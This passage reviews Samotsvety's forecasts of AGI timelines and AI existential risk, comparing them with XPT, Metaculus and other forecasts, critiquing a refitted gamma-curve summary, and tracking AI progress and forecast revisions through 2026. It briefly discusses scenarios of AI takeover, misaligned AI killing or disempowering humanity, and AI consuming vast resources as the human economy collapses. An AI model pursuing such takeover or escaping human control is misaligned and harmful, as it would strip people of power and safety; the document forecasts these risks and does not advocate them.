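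This could skew the comparison in either direction. The members' views changed by more than the figures suggest if the Turing test is harder to meet than the 2022 economic standard, and by less if it is easier.

Sempere thought the test could be much harder. In *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, a blog post published on the day of the meeting, Sempere (2023) compared it to the fictional Voight-Kampff test in *Blade Runner*, which identifies androids by asking about unusual emotions and memories. He listed ways in which AI systems might remain recognisable. Image models might keep drawing bad hands and teeth or carry hidden watermarks. Language models might miss recent news, write blandly, or understand little about the fears and shame that people rarely discuss. He had used the image generator DALL-E 2 to add a white shirt to a picture of himself, which he then used as his profile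 picture. The system's flaws had not made it less useful to him, and he thought such flaws would be a poor guide to how many artists it could replace. He wanted to forecast something closer to AI's effect on the world.

A commenter, aogara, raised the opposite problem, that an AI system might pass the Turing test and still have little economic effect. It might also pose no serious danger to humanity, because it might not pursue goals of its own, be well aligned, or lack the power to overcome people. On this view, the date when an AI passes the test is a poor guide to when AI will change the economy or could become dangerous.

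The commenter suggested forecasting economic growth or AI's share of what goes into production, either of which people could check every year. But economic effects might come later than the most dangerous abilities, so another option was to forecast the loss of human control directly. A third was to ask when world energy use would first be more than 30% above its previous annual record. That measure could register a takeover in which AI systems used vast resources while the human economy collapsed. Sempere objected to economic growth as a measure because it misses much of the value people get from things like Wikipedia.

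Yagudin agreed that the definition was flawed, but pointed to the instruction to read it "in spirit". The commenter partly accepted this but argued that people think of AGI too much as a single thing and should forecast abilities such as language, vision and robotics separately. Yagudin's answer barely addresses the commenter's main concern, since even a sensible reading of the definition leaves open whether the system will be cheap, widely used or dangerous.

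### Why a second set of figures circulates

Two days after Samotsvety published its forecasts, David Atkinson of Epoch AI posted a different summary of the same eight answers. Epoch AI used nearly identical numbers in its review.

| | Samotsvety's averages | Refitted figures |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 28% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 59% (Atkinson) or 60% (Epoch AI) |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 89% |
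| 10% chance by | 2026 | 2024 |
| 50% chance by | 2041 | 2043 |
| 90% chance by | 2164 | 2104 |

Atkinson first fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers, which fills in the years nobody had asked about. He then combined the eight curves by the geometric mean of odds. Each was the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t s^{k-1}e^{-s/\theta}\,ds$$

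Here $F(t)$ is the probability that AGI arrives within $t$ years. The numbers $k$ and $\theta$ set the curve's shape and scale, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As $t$ grows, $F(t)$ always approaches 100%, so the method assumes that AGI will eventually arrive, which F1 and F6 had both rejected.

The simplest gamma curve, with $k=1$, shows the effect most clearly. It assumes that if AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. If this curve matches F1's 50% chance by 2034, it gives 82% by 2050 and 99% by 2100, while F1 said 75% and 78%. Atkinson's method allows other values of $k$, which could fit the answers better, but no gamma curve can level off below 90%. Multiplying each member's curve by their probability that AGI ever arrives would have avoided the problem.

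Adamczewski found similar distortions in the gamma curves that researchers fitted to the survey of AI researchers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match three answers. The worst fits matched two of them and missed the 10% or 90% answer badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most of the curves fitted acceptably, and replacing them hardly changed the combined result. The distortion is more likely to matter for Samotsvety's forecast, because it had only eight forecasters and two of them rejected the curve's basic assumption.

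The refitted figures for 2030 and 2050 are reasonable because they are within four percentage points of Samotsvety's averages. For the earliest and latest dates, the members' own answers are safer to use. The refitted curve reaches 10% in 2024, earlier than any of the eight members said, and gives 89% for 2100, higher than six of them said.

### How others used the forecasts

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), published by Epoch AI, first appeared four days before Samotsvety's meeting and later replaced the group's 2022 figures with the new ones. Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem, and the ratings were then scaled to add up to 1 across five judgment-based forecasts. Samotsvety received the largest average weight, 0.40, with individual weights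 from 0.24 to 0.55. Metaculus came next with 0.23.

The 0.40 weight is the share of the staff's trust that went to Samotsvety, not the probability that Samotsvety was right. Epoch AI attributed the high weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus to the staff's familiarity with both groups and trust in their forecasting ability, so the weights add no new evidence that Samotsvety is accurate about AGI. Epoch AI's combined judgment-based forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2045, is also not an independent check on Samotsvety's forecast, because Samotsvety supplied the largest part of it.

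The refitted 28% for 2030 reached a wider audience through *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, which inferred from it that Samotsvety gave AGI about a 25% chance by 2029. But the article's summary table lists Samotsvety's forecast under the "same definition as above", a four-part Metaculus definition that includes robotic manipulation, which Samotsvety's definition does not require. 80,000 Hours says that robotics is lagging and could make the Metaculus definition harder to meet, so the table may make Samotsvety look more optimistic about AI progress than it was. The article also calls the group's members superforecasters, a title for the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project or at its successor company, but according to Samotsvety only a few of them were.

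## How the forecasts compare with others and with events since

While Samotsvety worked on its 2022 forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about a third of them in AI, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other threats. They worked alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

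In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI in almost the same way as Samotsvety's 2022 survey, so these answers are the most comparable to any of the group's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from the tournament itself, which defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

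| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. That is 38 times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe by 2100 and about six times the experts'. But Samotsvety's question set no deadline for the catastrophe and covered more outcomes.

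The missing deadline matters mainly for the comparison with superforecasters. Their figure for 2200 is three times their figure for 2100, so Samotsvety's is only about 13 times theirs if the later date is used. The experts' figure rises by only one percentage point between the two dates.

The broader outcome probably matters more, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive but powerless. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50% in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. If half of the catastrophes in Samotsvety's forecast involve extinction, the 38% becomes a 19% chance of extinction. That is still about six times the superforecasters' figure for 2200, but less than three times the experts'. Samotsvety's forecast would match the superforecasters' only if about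 one catastrophe in thirteen ended in extinction.

The XPT teams' reasons also suggest that the choice of outcome matters. Some of their arguments for a low risk were about how hard it would be to kill everyone, including the millions of people in very remote places. Those arguments have little bearing on whether AI could take power. The superforecasters also thought AI was more than five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction, and for the experts the ratio was four. Applying these ratios to the forecasts for 2200 gives about 17% for the superforecasters and 28% for the experts. This conversion is generous because humanity could recover from many disasters of that size. Differences between the questions could therefore explain most of the gap with the AI experts, but a large disagreement with the superforecasters probably remains.

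The real gap is wider than it looks. The survey question did not name a cause of extinction, so the superforecasters' 1% also covers nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes.

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format they answer in. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less.

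### Metaculus and the Future Fund on risk

A commenter on Samotsvety's post asked why its 25% for AI takeover was ten times the Metaculus estimate of 2–2.5%. The estimates differ partly because the Metaculus questions were about deaths rather than takeover. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and lists another, of 1.9%, with the extinction forecasts. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, Samotsvety's 25% would imply a 12.5% chance of extinction by takeover, still more than six times the 1.9% forecast.

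The Future Fund's estimate was closer to Samotsvety's. Hadshar lists the fund's estimate as 5.8% by 2070, with a lower threshold of 1.4% for its prizes. Samotsvety gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its 2022 forecasts for 2042 and 2100 gives about 52%. Multiplying that by the 38% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 gives roughly a 20% chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe at some point. That is more than three times the fund's estimate.

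### Timelines

The XPT's superforecasters also expected AGI much later than Samotsvety did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians below. Samotsvety's figure in the first row is the 52% from the straight line, and its other figures are the 2023 averages.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070, 2022 definition | 13% | 20% | about 52% |
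| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 31% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 63% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 81% |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2060 | 2046 | 2041 |

Only the first row uses nearly the same definition for everyone. In the next three rows, XPT participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, while Samotsvety forecast whether a system would pass the group's version of the Turing test. In the last row, the XPT question required a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game quickly. The AI experts' medians in the last four rows come from only five to nine people.

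The 13% is weaker evidence than the tournament forecasts because the institute offered no reward for accuracy in the closing survey and participants did not discuss their answers. Some answers also conflict. The superforecasters' median was 3.8% for a year of more than 15% economic growth by 2070, but 3% for the same event by 2100. The second median should be at least as high as the first, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

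At the end of October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker version of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Samotsvety's date of 2041 was very close to the second, but the two groups of forecasters held very different views about how dangerous AGI would be.

### The dispute over whom to trust

Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. He put Samotsvety above a pooled forecast from superforecasters, and gave little weight to Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers. He admitted he was biased about Samotsvety, but said he was fairly confident from personal experience.

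He complained that Metaculus's scoring rewards quick forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading the Carlsmith report. Metaculus also pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account. Another forecaster defended Lifland's ranking by comparing his personal record with the Metaculus community's pooled forecast. Lifland did slightly worse than the community when questions resolved but better over their whole lifetime, although the second measure favours individuals because few people forecast early on. If Samotsvety's other members were as good, the group's pooled forecast should comfortably beat the Metaculus one.

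This argument is stronger against Metaculus than against the XPT. The tournament's superforecasters spent months on their questions and wrote detailed rationales. Lack of effort may still partly explain their low estimates, since several participants later said their motivation had faded. Only 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 44% of the experts.

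Lifland dismissed expert surveys because most AI researchers do not see forecasting very powerful AI as their job, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. By that standard, the superforecasters' closing survey should also get less weight. Yagudin gave researchers' views more credit, saying that a survey of language-processing researchers had surprised him and moved him somewhat toward longer timelines and lower risk.

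When a commenter questioned the claim that Samotsvety was better than superforecasters, Lifland cited the group's INFER results and two superforecaster predictions that he considered plainly bad. In one, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that COVID cases would average more than 140,000 a day over a week. The commenter had found that question easy at the time, but objected that anyone can find a few mistakes by an elite group after the fact, and that a fair test would compare both groups on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome such a contest. He added that he had not searched a large archive for errors, since the superforecasters' public page showed only about five predictions at a time and he had checked it on perhaps 25 to 50 days.

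A superforecaster in the discussion agreed that superforecasters do not always try as hard as they could. He thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group, but noted that it was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment and lacked their more sophisticated methods for pooling forecasts.

Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest provides a little outside evidence. He named Samotsvety and Metaculus among the few forecasters with strong signs of real skill. A commenter pointed out that both rated the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster did, but warned that the sample was tiny. The contest also gives some reason to take Metaculus more seriously than Lifland did.

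Selection effects complicate all of these comparisons. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and the experts gave higher risk estimates. Samotsvety's members from within the movement also gave higher estimates than those from outside it, but even the outsiders put the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 23%. Halving that figure to allow for catastrophes that leave survivors gives 11.5%, which is less than twice the XPT experts' 7% for 2200 and almost four times the superforecasters' 3%.

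### How the XPT's forecasters scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
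| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are not independent, because all of them depend on how fast AI improves in general. They therefore favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a ratio much closer to the 2.5 to 1 given by the averages than to the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

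Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the full set of 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which favours pooled forecasts such as Samotsvety's.

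The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the case for using Samotsvety's short-range record as a reason to trust its forecasts of AI risk. Nobody knows yet which risk estimates were right, so forecasting skill may still help over long periods. Most participants were also already skilled, which makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

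Samotsvety did not take part as a group, so the scores do not show how well it would have done. The scores do give reason to doubt the superforecasters' long timelines, and so indirectly support the group's shorter ones. But Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that the superforecasters got wrong, though he noticed the error before the group made its first AI forecasts.

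### AI progress up to December 2026

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd himself had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

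Some forecasts were close rather than too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use, but their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low.

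These results make Samotsvety's 2023 definition of AGI harder to apply. A person in the top 5% for general knowledge would probably struggle to match 94% on FrontierMath, even with experts to consult, so the knowledge and reasoning that the Turing test demands may no longer be the obstacle they were in 2023. But a machine must still pass as human to meet the definition. The 2022 definition is easier to judge. Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, so AI has not yet transformed the world as that definition requires.

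The members' average forecasts in 2023 were a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 31% by 2030. If AGI does not arrive in 2026, and a forecaster learned nothing else, the chance by 2030 would now be:

$$\frac{0.31-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 23\%$$

Forecasters have learned a great deal else since then, and most of it points to faster progress.

### Lifland's later forecasts

Lifland has published a dated record of his views. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people at all cognitive work by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes these medians:

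| Date of forecast | Lifland's median year for AGI | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Suspected that people drawn to AI lean toward short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, including GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | New models of how soon AI could take over coding |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a revised model |

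AGI here mostly means AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though the first entry concerns transformative AI. Over the whole record, his forecasts moved toward earlier dates, but not steadily, since his median shifted later by four years during 2025.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Lifland's median for full automation of coding at a leading company moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his median for AI at the level of top experts moved earlier by about a year and a half.

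A much larger change followed in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest is higher than Samotsvety's 2023 average for AGI by 2030. The authors also think companies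 are not on track to align such a system, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised that figure to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but many other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin.

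Other analysts think the November update went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies cannot collect quickly, and a faster research team would not necessarily remove that limit. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused part of the acceleration.

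The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters is much further from Lifland's view. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's median year for AGI was 2050 in a survey that ended in May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. That median is nine years later than Samotsvety's 2023 average, despite three more years of rapid progress. But the panel answered before METR's report, and Todd found that most panelists' forecasts for FrontierMath had been even lower than his own.
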